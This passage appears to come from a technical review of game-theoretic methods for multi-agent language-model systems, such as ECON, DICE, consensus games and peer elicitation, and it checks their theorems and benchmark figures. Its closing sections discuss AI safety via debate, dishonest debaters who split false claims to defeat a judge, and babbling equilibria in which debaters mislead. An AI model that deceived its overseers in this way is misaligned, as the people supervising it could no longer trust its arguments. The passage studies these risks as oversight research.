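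Another test in *DICE* is closer to ECON's original goal because it removes the reward that DICE gives agents for keeping some randomness in their choice of settings. Without that reward, they learn ordinary best responses, as ECON's agents are supposed to. This version scored 80.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 86.3% on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Three agents that used fixed settings instead of learning them did better, scoring 84.0% and 90.6%. The result may not carry over to ECON, which used other models and rewards, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. Still, it weakens the case that seeking a Bayesian Nash equilibrium made ECON accurate.

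### Has anyone else reproduced the results?

There appears to be no independent replication of ECON's main results. The benchmark tracker Wizwand lists scores for ECON on three benchmarks that the ECON paper doesn't use: 86.9% on BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks), 66% on LongBench (questions about long documents) and 73.5% on MMLU-CF (a knowledge test). The scores may come from another team that ran ECON as a baseline, but they can't confirm the original gains because the listing doesn't give the experiment, the language model or the number of tokens used.

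The main results tables in *DICE* have no row for ECON. On TravelPlanner, the results for DICE with GPT-4 are identical to those in the ECON paper: 7.2% and 9.3% on the validation and test sets when the system has to look up information, and 12.9% and 15.2% when it doesn't. The four exact matches suggest that Xie and colleagues reused the earlier results under the new name, in which case the DICE figures are not a second measurement.

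The code released by Xie and colleagues makes a replication possible, but its default tests use only 10 to 30 problems, too few to be conclusive. With 30 problems and an accuracy of 80%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points, more than twice ECON's average lead over debate. The documentation's sample output shows ten correct answers out of ten both with and without the equilibrium step, so those problems are too easy to test whether the step helps.

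## What happens when the game has several equilibria?

When a game has several equilibria, a proof that one exists does not show which one the agents will reach. Suppose two agents each choose convention A or B. Each earns 1 if both choose A, 0.5 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |

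The game has three equilibria: both agents choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3 and receives an average payoff of 1/3. All three meet the definition that ECON aims for, but the highest payoff is three times the lowest.

In *DICE* (June 2026), Xie and colleagues name this as the main limitation of ECON, which four of the five *DICE* authors also worked on. *DICE* changes the payoffs so that the game has only one equilibrium. This works under a condition that is hard to check for language models, and the agents usually do worse as measured by their original payoffs.

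### A public record and private histories

DICE stands for Discounted Incomplete-information Coordination via Entropy. Its main addition to ECON's game is a public record of everything all agents can see, such as a shared chat or a coordinator's messages. Each agent's private history now contains this record as well as its own observations, actions and rewards.

A function $G$ turns the agents' actions into the next entry in the record:

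$$y^t = G(a_1^t, \dots, a_N^t), \qquad R_i^t = \phi_i(s^t, y^t)$$

Here $y^t$ is the new entry, $s^t$ is the current state and $R_i^t$ is agent $i$'s reward. The agents share nothing if $G$ always produces the same entry, and they see everything if it records every action. Different choices of $G$ can therefore represent an open debate, a debate with a judge, or a system like ECON. One restriction is that an action affects the immediate reward only through the public record, so anything an agent does privately can benefit it only by changing a later state.

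The existence theorem assumes finite sets of states, actions and observations, bounded rewards, and agents that remember their histories. The proof cuts the game off after a fixed number of steps. The shortened game is finite, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Discounting makes distant rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, everything after step 1,000 accounts for less than 0.005% of the largest possible total discounted reward. As the cut-off moves further out, the equilibria of the shortened games have a limit that is an equilibrium of the full game. This argument avoids the errors in ECON's existence proof, but it gives no reason to expect the equilibrium to be a good one.

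### Two ways to keep losing

Xie and colleagues measure regret by comparing the agents' combined payoff, $W$, with that of a reference set of strategies, $\pi^*$:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T}\big(W(\pi^*) - W(\pi^k)\big)\right]$$

Here $\pi^k$ is the set of strategies at learning step $k$. In the example, the combined payoff is 2 if both agents choose A and 1 if both choose B. If learning leaves them at B with a probability of at least 20% at every step, they lose an average of at least 0.2 per step compared with choosing A, or at least 2,000 over 10,000 steps. Regret then grows linearly with the number of steps, even though the agents are always at an equilibrium.

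The theorem assumes that this mis-selection persists and does not show that any particular learning method causes it. It also covers agents that settle on B permanently, so linear regret is not evidence that the agents keep changing conventions.

The paper also gives a lower bound on the loss from what it calls defensive mixing, where an agent varies its proposals because a critic could prepare an attack on one it always made. Suppose the agent keeps choosing every action at least 5% of the time, and in 80% of debates its best action is worth at least 0.5 more than its worst. It then loses at least 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.02 per debate on average, compared with the best reply to what the others did.

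To turn that loss into regret, Xie and colleagues must assume that one fixed strategy is best against every move the other agents might still make, which is false in matching pennies. An agent with such a strategy has no reason to vary its proposals, so the assumption rules out much of the conflict that was supposed to cause defensive mixing. They also assume that the agent's own gains raise the combined payoff.

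### Rewarding randomness

DICE adds a bonus for unpredictable choices to each agent's payoff. For a single decision, the new payoff is

$$J_i(\pi) = U_i(\pi) + \alpha_i H(\pi_i), \qquad H(\pi_i) = -\sum_a \pi_i(a)\log \pi_i(a)$$

Here $U_i$ is the original expected payoff and $H$ is entropy, a measure of randomness. Entropy is 0 for an agent that always makes the same choice and 0.69 for one that chooses between two options with equal probability. The temperature $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the bonus. It is separate from the text-generation temperature, which is one of the settings a DICE agent chooses. In a game with several steps, the agent receives a discounted bonus at each step.

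With this bonus, an agent's best strategy is the logit response:

$$\pi_i(a) = \frac{e^{Q_i(a)/\alpha_i}}{\sum_b e^{Q_i(b)/\alpha_i}}$$

$Q_i(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ given the other agents' strategies. If two actions have expected payoffs of 0.8 and 0.7, the agent chooses the better one 52% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.1, and almost always at 0.01.

A quantal response equilibrium is a set of strategies in which every agent plays the logit response to the others. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced the idea in 1995. It can describe people who usually, but not always, choose their best option (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Every finite game has at least one such equilibrium, which is also a Nash equilibrium of the game with the entropy bonus (*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions*, 2023). DICE's version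 is called heterogeneous because the temperature can differ between agents and between histories.

Researchers had used quantal response equilibria in multi-agent learning before DICE applied them to language models. *Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains agents towards such an equilibrium, and *Linear Convergence of Independent Natural Policy Gradient in Games with Entropy Regularization* (2024) studies how quickly learning converges to one.

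### What a unique equilibrium costs

In the A/B game, suppose each agent expects the other to choose A with probability $p$. Choosing A is then worth $p$, and choosing B is worth $0.5(1-p)$. With the same temperature for both agents, an equilibrium must satisfy

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(1.5p - 0.5)/\alpha}}$$

Solving this equation at several temperatures gives:

| Temperature | Probability of choosing A at equilibrium | Expected payoff per agent, without the bonus |
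|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007, 0.27 or nearly 1 | 0.49, 0.34 or 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the three original equilibria remain with small changes. At 0.5 there is only one equilibrium, but the agents choose different conventions about 31% of the time, so each earns 0.67 instead of 1. At a temperature of 1, they earn less than the 0.5 they would get by always choosing B together.

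The unique equilibrium favours A in this game, but it need not favour the best convention in others. Suppose two agents can each choose to split a task or solve all of it. An agent that chooses to split earns 1 if the other does too and 0 otherwise, while an agent that solves the whole task earns 0.7 either way. The best equilibrium is for both to split the task, but at a temperature of 0.3, each agent chooses to split only 13% of the time in the only quantal response equilibrium. The entropy bonus makes each agent's partner less predictable, which favours the safe option of solving the whole task.

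If two conventions are equally good, agents at a high temperature settle on neither. In the earlier game, where agents get a payoff of 1 for matching on R or W, the only equilibrium at temperatures above 0.5 has both agents choosing R or W with equal probability, so they match half the time.

The bonus may also help explain debate's linear regret. Xie and colleagues blame that regret on persistent mixing, and they list entropy regularisation, which is DICE's own method, as a possible cause of the mixing. Suppose an agent has one option that always earns 1 and another that always earns 0. At a temperature of 0.5, the agent's DICE equilibrium has it choosing the worse option 12% of the time. It therefore earns an average of 0.12 less per question than if it always chose the better option, so its regret grows linearly with the number of questions.

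DICE's regret bound uses a different benchmark, the quantal response equilibrium itself, so an agent that keeps making those 12% of bad choices has no regret by that measure. The difference between debate's linear regret and DICE's bounded regret therefore comes partly from the choice of benchmark.

Lowering the temperature gradually could recover some of the lost payoff. In the A/B game, agents that started at a temperature of 0.5 and followed the equilibrium as the temperature fell to 0.1 would end up choosing A almost every time. Xie and colleagues prove that quantal response equilibria approach Bayesian Nash equilibria as temperatures approach zero, but they keep DICE's temperatures above zero.

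### Temperature against coupling

DICE's uniqueness theorem requires the lowest temperature to exceed a number called the coupling constant, $L_c$. Coupling is high when agents' changes reinforce each other. In the A/B game, if one agent chooses A more often, A becomes more attractive to the other, which gives the first agent more reason to choose it. Formally, $L_c$ is the smallest number for which

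$$\sum_i \big\langle \nabla_i U_i(\pi) - \nabla_i U_i(\pi'),\; \pi_i - \pi_i' \big\rangle \;\le\; L_c\,\|\pi - \pi'\|^2$$

for every two sets of strategies $\pi$ and $\pi'$. The left side measures how far the agents' incentives move in the same direction as their strategies, and the right side scales with the size of the change.

Suppose both agents in the A/B game raise their probability of choosing A by $d$. For each agent, the advantage of A over B grows by $1.5d$, so the left side is $2 \times 1.5d \times d = 3d^2$. Each agent's two probabilities change by a total of $2d$, so the squared distance is $(2d)^2 + (2d)^2 = 8d^2$. No other change gives a higher ratio, so $L_c = 3/8 = 0.375$.

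The theorem therefore guarantees a single equilibrium above a temperature of 0.375, where each agent's payoff is about 0.83. But the extra equilibria already disappear at about 0.16, where the remaining one still gives a payoff above 0.99. Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in their own version of the game, in which the payoff for B is 0.7. Their sufficient condition guaranteed a unique equilibrium at a temperature of 0.425, but the equilibrium was already unique at about 0.261.

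They also give a simpler condition that does not require measuring $L_c$, but it is far too strict for long tasks. With three agents, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, it requires a temperature above 15,000, at which agents would choose almost completely at random.

#### Does zero coupling mean full cooperation?

Xie and colleagues write that a game with zero coupling is "fully cooperative", but cooperation and zero coupling do not always go together. Agents in the A/B game always receive the same payoff, yet their coupling is 0.375. In matching pennies, one player wins exactly when the other loses. Any change in strategy that reinforces one player's incentive therefore weakens the other's by the same amount, so the left side of the inequality is always zero.

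The same cancellation occurs in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, where the players choose once and their payoffs add up to zero. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) states the corresponding result that such a game, with an entropy bonus, has exactly one quantal response equilibrium at any positive temperature. Coupling is also zero when agents do not affect each other.

Zero coupling can mean either pure conflict or independence. This also affects ECON's model of debate as a contest for a fixed total payoff. In a one-shot contest of this kind between two debaters, any positive temperature would make the equilibrium unique.

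In *DICE*, Xie and colleagues expect the method to help most when coupling is high compared with the temperature, because the agents then depend heavily on each other. But the uniqueness theorem applies only when the temperature is higher than the coupling.

A group can also settle when the game has several equilibria. Suppose all agents share one payoff, as in the A/B game. If one agent changes its strategy and increases its own payoff plus bonus, the shared payoff plus all agents' bonuses increases by the same amount. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) calls this sum a regularised potential. Agents that take turns improving their strategies keep raising this sum, so they cannot cycle between conventions, but they may settle on B.

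### What linear convergence requires

Xie and colleagues also prove that learning converges linearly, meaning the distance to the equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed percentage at every step. If an agent's loss starts at 1 and shrinks by 10% per step, its total loss never exceeds 10, however long training lasts. This is why their regret bound does not grow with $T$.

A temperature above the coupling constant is not enough for this result. The theorem also requires:

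- incentives that change smoothly as strategies change
- a minimum probability for every action throughout learning
- sufficiently small steps
- exact knowledge of the payoff slopes that determine each step

The guaranteed percentage can be tiny. In the A/B game at a temperature of 0.5, with every probability kept above 10%, the theorem guarantees only that the distance halves within roughly 10,000 steps. Repeating the logit response would shrink the distance by at least a quarter each step. The guarantee is therefore a poor predictor of training time, even in a game with two actions.

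Another gap in the proof is that it treats two definitions of equilibrium as the same, although they can differ in tasks with several steps. One definition uses the regularised payoff, which includes bonuses for future randomness, while the other uses DICE's logit response, whose values leave those bonuses out. An agent maximising the regularised payoff might therefore choose an action because it leads to more varied options later, an advantage the logit response does not count. The definitions agree for a single decision, such as choosing settings for one mathematics question.

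### From theorem to working systems

Both versions of DICE normally keep ECON's arrangement of one coordinator and three execution models. DICE-PC, where PC stands for prompt control, also keeps the language models frozen and has small networks choose their settings, which now include access to tools. The coordinator's message is limited to 70 tokens.

For each agent, one network proposes a short list of settings and another predicts each setting's reward. The agent then chooses a setting using the logit response. At a temperature of 0.1, predicted rewards of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.60 give probabilities of 57%, 35% and 8%. This corrects a weakness in ECON, where a network could predict rewards accurately without choosing the settings that earned the most. However, the theorem assumes a fixed set of actions, and the list of settings changes as the networks learn.

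The reward on mathematics and logic tasks also changes, to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. An execution model is no longer rewarded for resembling the coordinator's answer, so agreeing on a wrong answer earns it nothing. This requires an answer key during training.

DICE-FT fine-tunes the execution models themselves by training small sets of added parameters. It treats each token as a decision with its own entropy bonus. The temperature is 0.1 where the original model's next-token prediction is uncertain and 0.01 elsewhere.

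Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their exact convergence theorem does not cover DICE-FT. The theorem uses exact payoff slopes, but DICE-FT estimates them from a limited number of outputs, limits the size of updates and relies on imperfect predictions. They prove a weaker result in which each step shrinks the distance to equilibrium but can add some error:

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho D_k + \varepsilon$$

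If $\rho$ is 0.9 and the error $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.01, the guarantee is only that the distance ends up at about 0.1 or less. Xie and colleagues track several sources of error but do not calculate how close DICE-FT gets to equilibrium.

They also did not verify the uniqueness condition on the main reasoning and planning benchmarks, because calculating the coupling between full language models would take too much computation. Instead, they tracked how much training changed the models' output probabilities. They say that the condition requires these changes to be small, but that small changes do not prove it holds.

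### A test in a card game

The most direct test of the theory uses Text-Hanabi, a version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. Xie and colleagues kept two Qwen3-4B models frozen and trained only a small decision network for each.

| Learning method | Score |
|---|---|
| DICE, different temperatures | 18.7 |
| DICE, one temperature | 17.1 |
| Debate-style updates | 15.8 |
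| No entropy bonus | 14.3 |

The entropy bonus improved the score, but quadrupling the temperatures lowered it to 15.4, even though the estimated margin between temperature and coupling rose from 0.074 to 0.118. With a quarter of the normal temperature, the score was 16.1. The drop at high temperatures fits the trade-off in the A/B game, where a temperature well above the uniqueness threshold lowers the payoff.

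The reported margin does not establish that the equilibrium is unique. Coupling cannot be negative, so the margin cannot exceed the lowest temperature, and a margin of 0.074 is impossible with the stated minimum temperature of 0.01. The theorem also requires the highest coupling across all possible strategies, which an estimate made during training may miss.

### Accuracy and tokens on the main benchmarks

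Xie and colleagues evaluated DICE on what they count as eleven benchmarks, covering reasoning, planning, information gathering and cooperative games. For the six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the table adds the scores from choosing among several runs to the one-run scores given earlier. Every system used the same 4-billion-parameter model:

| System | Average accuracy, one run | Average accuracy, choosing among several runs |
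|---|---|---|
| One model | 76.4% | 77.9% |
| Three agents, fixed settings | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Three agents, DICE-PC | 79.8% | 81.2% |

With eight runs each, DICE-PC beat agents with fixed settings by 1.8 points. It beat a single model that chose among several attempts by 3.3 points, with what the paper describes as a matched number of tokens. Both gains are smaller than the headline gain of 4.3 points, which compares DICE-PC with the best 4-billion-parameter baseline on each benchmark. That comparison excludes a 14-billion-parameter model using self-consistency with 64 samples. Including it would reduce the gain to about 2.5 points, although that baseline may need more computation.

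It is unclear how DICE-PC picks the best of its eight runs. Xie and colleagues compare its advantage to pass@K, a score that counts a question as solved if any of K attempts is right. If DICE-PC needs the answer key to pick a run, it could not pick one for new questions. The single-run scores avoid this problem.

The token counts are also hard to reconcile. On AIME 2024, DICE-PC reportedly uses about 4,200 tokens per problem, compared with 1,100 for a single model. But eight runs with three agents produce 24 answers, which leaves only 175 tokens for each. If each answer took 1,100 tokens, the total would be about 26,000. In that case, the supposedly matched single model might have had far fewer tokens than DICE-PC.

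DICE-FT beat the best multi-agent fine-tuning baseline of the same size by 8.5 points on average, but that baseline was weak, averaging 71.3% compared with 76.4% for a single model given worked examples. DICE-FT averaged 79.8%, which is 1.4 points below DICE-PC. The deployment advice in *DICE* nevertheless puts DICE-FT's average advantage at 4.2 points.

The gains were larger in some cooperative games. In Hanabi, DICE-FT with 32-billion-parameter models scored 22.8, compared with 17.3 for a fine-tuned multi-agent baseline and 15.7 for debate. Specialised programs that do not use language models scored about 24. In Overcooked-AI, where agents cook together in a shared kitchen, DICE-FT scored 121.6 with about 2,900 tokens per episode, while the fine-tuned baseline scored 109.7 with 3,000. A single GPT-4 Turbo model scored 182.7 with 3,700 tokens.

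Xie and colleagues also estimate that DICE needs only a fourteenth as much shared text as debate. In their example, each of three debating agents reads 5,000 tokens from its peers over five steps, while each DICE agent reads 350 from the coordinator. This estimate omits the answers the coordinator must read. If each answer is 500 tokens long, the coordinator reads 7,500 tokens, and the three agents read another 1,050. The total of 8,550 is about 43% less than the 15,000 for debate, whereas the original estimate implies a 93% reduction.

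Training requires additional compute. Outside Text-Hanabi, it took about 6 to 12 GPU-hours per group of benchmarks for DICE-PC and 18 to 24 for DICE-FT.

On planning tasks with many constraints, the agents in DICE sometimes settled on a bad convention, agreeing on plans that met common-sense requirements but broke hard constraints, such as a budget. Xie and colleagues report that this happened more often than failure to converge.

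## Which other games have been proposed, and what does each guarantee?

DICE gives a game a single equilibrium by rewarding randomness, but this can lower the agents' original payoffs. Other designs change different parts of the game, such as the order of moves, the reward for agreement, or the judge's ability to check what the players write. Some have guarantees about truthfulness, which ECON and DICE lack.

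### Paying agents to contribute

Agents that share the credit for an answer may leave the work to each other. Economists study this problem with public goods games, in which each player pays for its own contribution but everyone shares the benefit. *Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) adapts these games to language models in MAC-SPGG (Multi-Agent Cooperation Sequential Public Goods Game). Agents take turns writing an answer after reading either the previous agent's output or all the earlier outputs. The last output is the group's answer.

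Each agent's payoff is

$$R_i = -\ell_i(c_i) + \frac{\rho}{n}\,C - P\cdot\mathbf{1}(C<B) + \gamma\,\frac{c_i}{B}\,C$$

Here $c_i$ is the quality score of agent $i$'s output, $\ell_i$ is the amount of resources, such as tokens, used to produce it, $C$ is the group's score and $n$ is the number of agents. The first two terms form an ordinary public goods game, with $\rho$ setting the size of the shared benefit. The third term subtracts a penalty $P$ from every agent's payoff if the group's score falls below a threshold $B$. The last term is a bonus, scaled by $\gamma$, that grows with both the agent's own score and the group's.

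Suppose three agents can each contribute any amount from 0 to 1, each unit lowers the contributor's payoff by 1, and the group's score is the sum of the contributions. Let $\rho = 1.8$, $B = 1$, $P = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1.5$. Each unit then creates a total benefit of 1.8, but its contributor receives only 0.6 of that. Without the fine or the bonus, no agent contributes, although each would get a payoff of 0.8 if all three contributed fully.

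With the fine alone, only the last agent contributes. If the first two contribute nothing, the last one loses 0.4 by contributing 1 and 0.5 by letting the group fail, so it contributes. The first two can predict this, so they contribute nothing.

With the bonus, the last agent earns at least 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1 by contributing fully and gives up 1, whatever the others did. The second agent can predict this and also does best by contributing fully, as does the first. Reasoning backward in this way gives the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response after any possible sequence of earlier moves.

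| Payoff | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared benefit only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With the fine | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With the fine and the bonus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the fine and the 2025 bonus | 0.267 | 1 | 1 |

The last row comes from a 2025 version of the paper, which uses the same parameter values but bases the bonus on the previous agent's contribution instead of the group's score. With that bonus, the first agent contributes just enough to make the second willing to contribute fully.

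Under the general theorem, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every agent contributes a positive amount and the group meets the threshold. The positive contributions follow directly from an assumption that every output scores above zero, which is made because language models always write something. The theorem also requires $\rho/n$ to exceed the highest marginal cost, which in the example means $\rho > 3$. At $\rho = 3.3$, each unit an agent contributes returns 1.1 to that agent, more than its marginal cost of 1, so the agents would contribute fully without any bonus. The theorem therefore covers games that have no free-riding to remove, and its conditions exclude the example in which the bonus does remove free-riding.

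The proof in the 2025 version also adds up the agents' contributions, but the working system uses only the last agent's score as the group's score. In that system, early agents affect the shared benefit only if the last agent uses their work.

As in ECON, small trained networks choose each model's text-generation settings. With three models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, MAC-SPGG scored 95% on GSM8K, compared with 84% for a majority vote and 86% for debate. But the strongest of the three, Qwen3-8B, scored 92% alone with worked examples. In a separate test, a chain of three Qwen3-8B copies scored 94% with the MAC-SPGG mechanism and 77% without it, while a single copy without worked examples scored 89%. Much of the mechanism's benefit may therefore come from recovering accuracy lost by chaining the models. The order of the models also mattered, with accuracy falling to between 61% and 72%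 when the smallest went last.

### Making one model agree with itself

A language model can contradict itself depending on how a user queries it. It might answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, yet rate Honolulu as more likely when given both options. *The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turns these two uses of one model into two players, a generator and a discriminator.

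A coin flip, which only the generator sees, decides whether the generator is instructed to give a correct or an incorrect answer. The generator picks its answer from a fixed list of candidates. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses which instruction the generator received. Both players earn 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise.

This payoff rewards a shared code, whether or not the code is true. If the generator uses "Nairobi" for correct and "Honolulu" for incorrect, and the discriminator reads them that way, neither player can gain by changing alone. To discourage such equilibria, Jacob and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from the model's original probabilities. If the discriminator's strategy stayed fixed, the generator's would approach

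$$\pi_G(y \mid v) \;\propto\; \pi_G^{(1)}(y \mid v)\; e^{\pi_D(v \mid y)/(2\lambda)}$$

Here $y$ is an answer, $v$ is the instruction, $\pi_G^{(1)}$ is the generator's original probability, $\pi_D$ is the discriminator's probability and $\lambda$ sets the penalty. Suppose the generator, when told to answer correctly, initially gives Chicago 60% and Honolulu 40%, while the discriminator rates them 30% and 80% likely to be correct. With the published penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$ and the discriminator held fixed, the generator's probability for Honolulu would rise to 89%. In the full game, the discriminator also adjusts.

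Each player repeatedly responds to the other's average past strategy, and its total regret grows only logarithmically. The average joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy. This set is larger than the set of Nash equilibria because the players' choices may be correlated. Jacob and colleagues note that a small change to the penalty would make the current strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium. They did not make this change because the strategies already settled well in practice.

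None of these guarantees ensures that the answer is correct. If the generator and discriminator both initially favour the same wrong answer, the penalty keeps them close to it.

The learning takes little compute because it adjusts probabilities and generates no new text. With four candidates, 5,000 updates at about 40 microseconds each take 0.2 seconds, plus the time the model takes to score the candidates.

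On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the game raised the accuracy of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, from 47.3% to 58.7%. A simpler method that doesn't use a game reached 56.5%. It compares each answer's probability when the prompt asks for a correct answer with its probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect one. On MMLU with LLaMA-13B, this method did not raise accuracy, while the game raised it from 41.7% to 44.9%. On GSM8K, LLaMA-13B scored 23.0% with the game, barely above the 22.5% it scored with a majority vote over 20 samples.

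#### Matching the whole ranking

*Truth or Deceit?* (Zhang, Zang and Kainz, 2024) builds on this design with the Bayesian decoding game. A generator and a verifier each rank all the candidate answers, and both earn 1 if their rankings match. Any shared ranking is an equilibrium, just as any shared answer was in the earlier agreement game. With $n$ candidates there are $n!$ such equilibria, or 24 for a question with four options.

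To narrow these down, they subtract a penalty equal to the largest gap between the probabilities the players assign to an answer, and start both players from the model's original judgements. Each player then responds to the other's latest strategy instead of the average of its past strategies. Their theorem states that this process converges to an equilibrium, but not that the top-ranked answer is correct. A second stage uses a separate measure of clarity to flag answers near the boundary between correct and incorrect.

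The new game usually settled within 100 updates, while the consensus game took about 3,000 in one example. Zhang, Zang and Kainz list the consensus game as having no convergence guarantee, although Jacob and colleagues give one for average play. Across eight combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy averaged 60.1% for the new game, 59.0% for the consensus game and 50.6% for ordinary ranking. The NeurIPS 2025 version, *From Self-Check to Consensus*, reports a 12.4% improvement on MMLU for the newer DeepSeek-7B.

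### Paying for informative reports

The consensus game rewards agreement, so it can reward shared mistakes. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that gives agents no reward for agreeing by default. A generator writes answers, and several discriminators, each a different language model, label every answer right or wrong. The rewards depend only on how the discriminators' labels relate to each other, so the game needs no answer key.

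For each pair of discriminators, the system splits the answers into two batches and counts the four possible pairs of labels in each batch. It then calculates each batch's determinant, which is the number of answers both call right times the number both call wrong, minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. The reward is the product of the two determinants.

Suppose each batch has ten answers. In each batch, the discriminators agree that four are right and four are wrong, and they disagree once in each direction. Each batch's determinant is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, so the payoff is 15 × 15 = 225. If one discriminator instead labels every answer right, both determinants are zero and so is its payoff. This removes the incentive to use the "always answer X" rule, which earned the maximum payoff in the earlier agreement game.

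Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with at least two discriminators and four answers, a discriminator maximises its expected payment by reporting its honest judgement, whatever the others do. But other strategies can earn the same payment. For example, a discriminator that reverses every label gets a determinant of 1 × 1 − 4 × 4 = −15 in each batch, and the product is again 225. The learning rule avoids such strategies by keeping each discriminator close to a reference strategy, such as truthful reporting. Chen, Zhu and colleagues state that, with this kind of learning, regret is sublinear and the current strategies converge to a truthful Nash equilibrium.

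"Truthful" here means that a discriminator reports what it believes, even if it is mistaken. The theorem also takes each discriminator's judgement as given, but real models could learn to judge something other than correctness. If two discriminators called every long answer right and every short one wrong, and each batch had five of each, the determinant would be 25 and the payment 625. They would earn almost three times as much as in the honest example without judging correctness.

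Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that the method improved factual accuracy by more than 10% over existing methods in tests on ARC, MMLU and GPQA. Some models with 7 billion parameters that used the method matched or beat models with 65 billion.

### Prompts as strategies

Players in the games described so far choose scores, rankings or labels, but in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025), a player's strategy is a prompt. Two players each write a prompt for a fixed language model, which turns the prompt into probabilities over actions, and the chosen actions determine the payoffs. At an LLM-Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching to another available prompt.

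If each player has a finite list of prompts and can choose among them at random, an equilibrium exists by the same reasoning as Nash's theorem. There may be several equilibria, and the result gives no method for reaching one. An equilibrium holds only for the prompts on the list, since a new prompt could give a player a reason to switch.

Zhu also proves that, against a fixed opponent, choosing a prompt never earns more than choosing actions directly. It can earn less, because the model may be unable to produce the best behaviour. In matching pennies, suppose a player earns 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and the opponent always plays tails. The player would earn 1 by choosing tails directly. If the player's only two prompts make the model choose tails 10% and 30% of the time, the best response is the second prompt, which earns 0.3 on average. The paper illustrates the concept with a case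 study of a strategic game. Its theorems do not cover whether answers are correct.

### Arguing before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game to help people supervise AI on questions too complicated for them to judge directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent gave the most true, useful information.

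In a finite two-player zero-sum game, each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium, so which equilibrium the players reach does not change how often each wins. The judge's rule determines whether the honest agent usually wins.

The main theoretical claim is an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. If both agents play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. If the judge evaluated answers directly, it could settle only questions in NP, where a correct solution is quick to check.

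The judge saves so much work because it reads only one of many possible debates. If a debate has 20 statements and each agent always has ten options, there are $10^{20}$ possible debates, but the judge reads just 20 statements. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally, which may require them to search a large part of the other debates.

Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a simple classifier as the judge. The agents competed to influence its classification by revealing pixels. This competition raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment suggests that competition can inform a limited judge, but it did not involve arguments in language.

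#### Limiting the debaters' work

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) propose a game that limits the honest debater's computation as well as the judge's. For example, suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a 1,024-step calculation but agree on the starting numbers. The judge asks each for the value after step 512. If the answers differ, the judge searches the first half in the same way, and if they match, it searches the second. After ten such questions, the judge has only one disputed step to check. The honest debater has to do the calculation only once, and a dishonest one can't win by having more computing power.

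In the general version, a debater's expected payoff is the probability that the judge accepts its side. The protocol guarantees that the debater on the correct side has a strategy that runs within a stated time limit and wins with at least a certain probability, whatever its opponent does. If that probability is 90%, the judge reaches the correct answer at least 90% of the time at every equilibrium in which the strategy is available. The guarantee requires that the judge can carry out the protocol's checks reliably, and training still has to find good strategies.

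Some arguments have flaws that even an honest expert can't find in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting a false claim into many plausible smaller ones. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this. A prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each a probability, so the estimator doesn't have to locate the exact flaw. An honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, which roughly means that small errors in those probabilities don't change its conclusion.

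*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) criticises how this line of work uses game theory. It argues that the 2018 paper mentions a zero-sum game without analysing it formally, that the doubly-efficient version constructs a game only for analysis and training, and that the prover-estimator game requires someone to observe a state that is supposed to be unobserved. If that last objection is right, a real judge may be unable to assign the payoffs that the prover-estimator guarantee depends on.

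### Debaters that mislead or echo each other

A judge that cannot check claims may gain nothing from competition between debaters. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) models two debaters that defend opposite answers and each want the judge to choose their own. Their payoffs depend only on the verdict. If the judge finds a confident tone convincing, both debaters write confidently whichever answer is right, so their messages carry no information about which answer that is. This is called a babbling equilibrium. The paper proves that, at the worst equilibrium, even an ideal judge does no better than without a debate.

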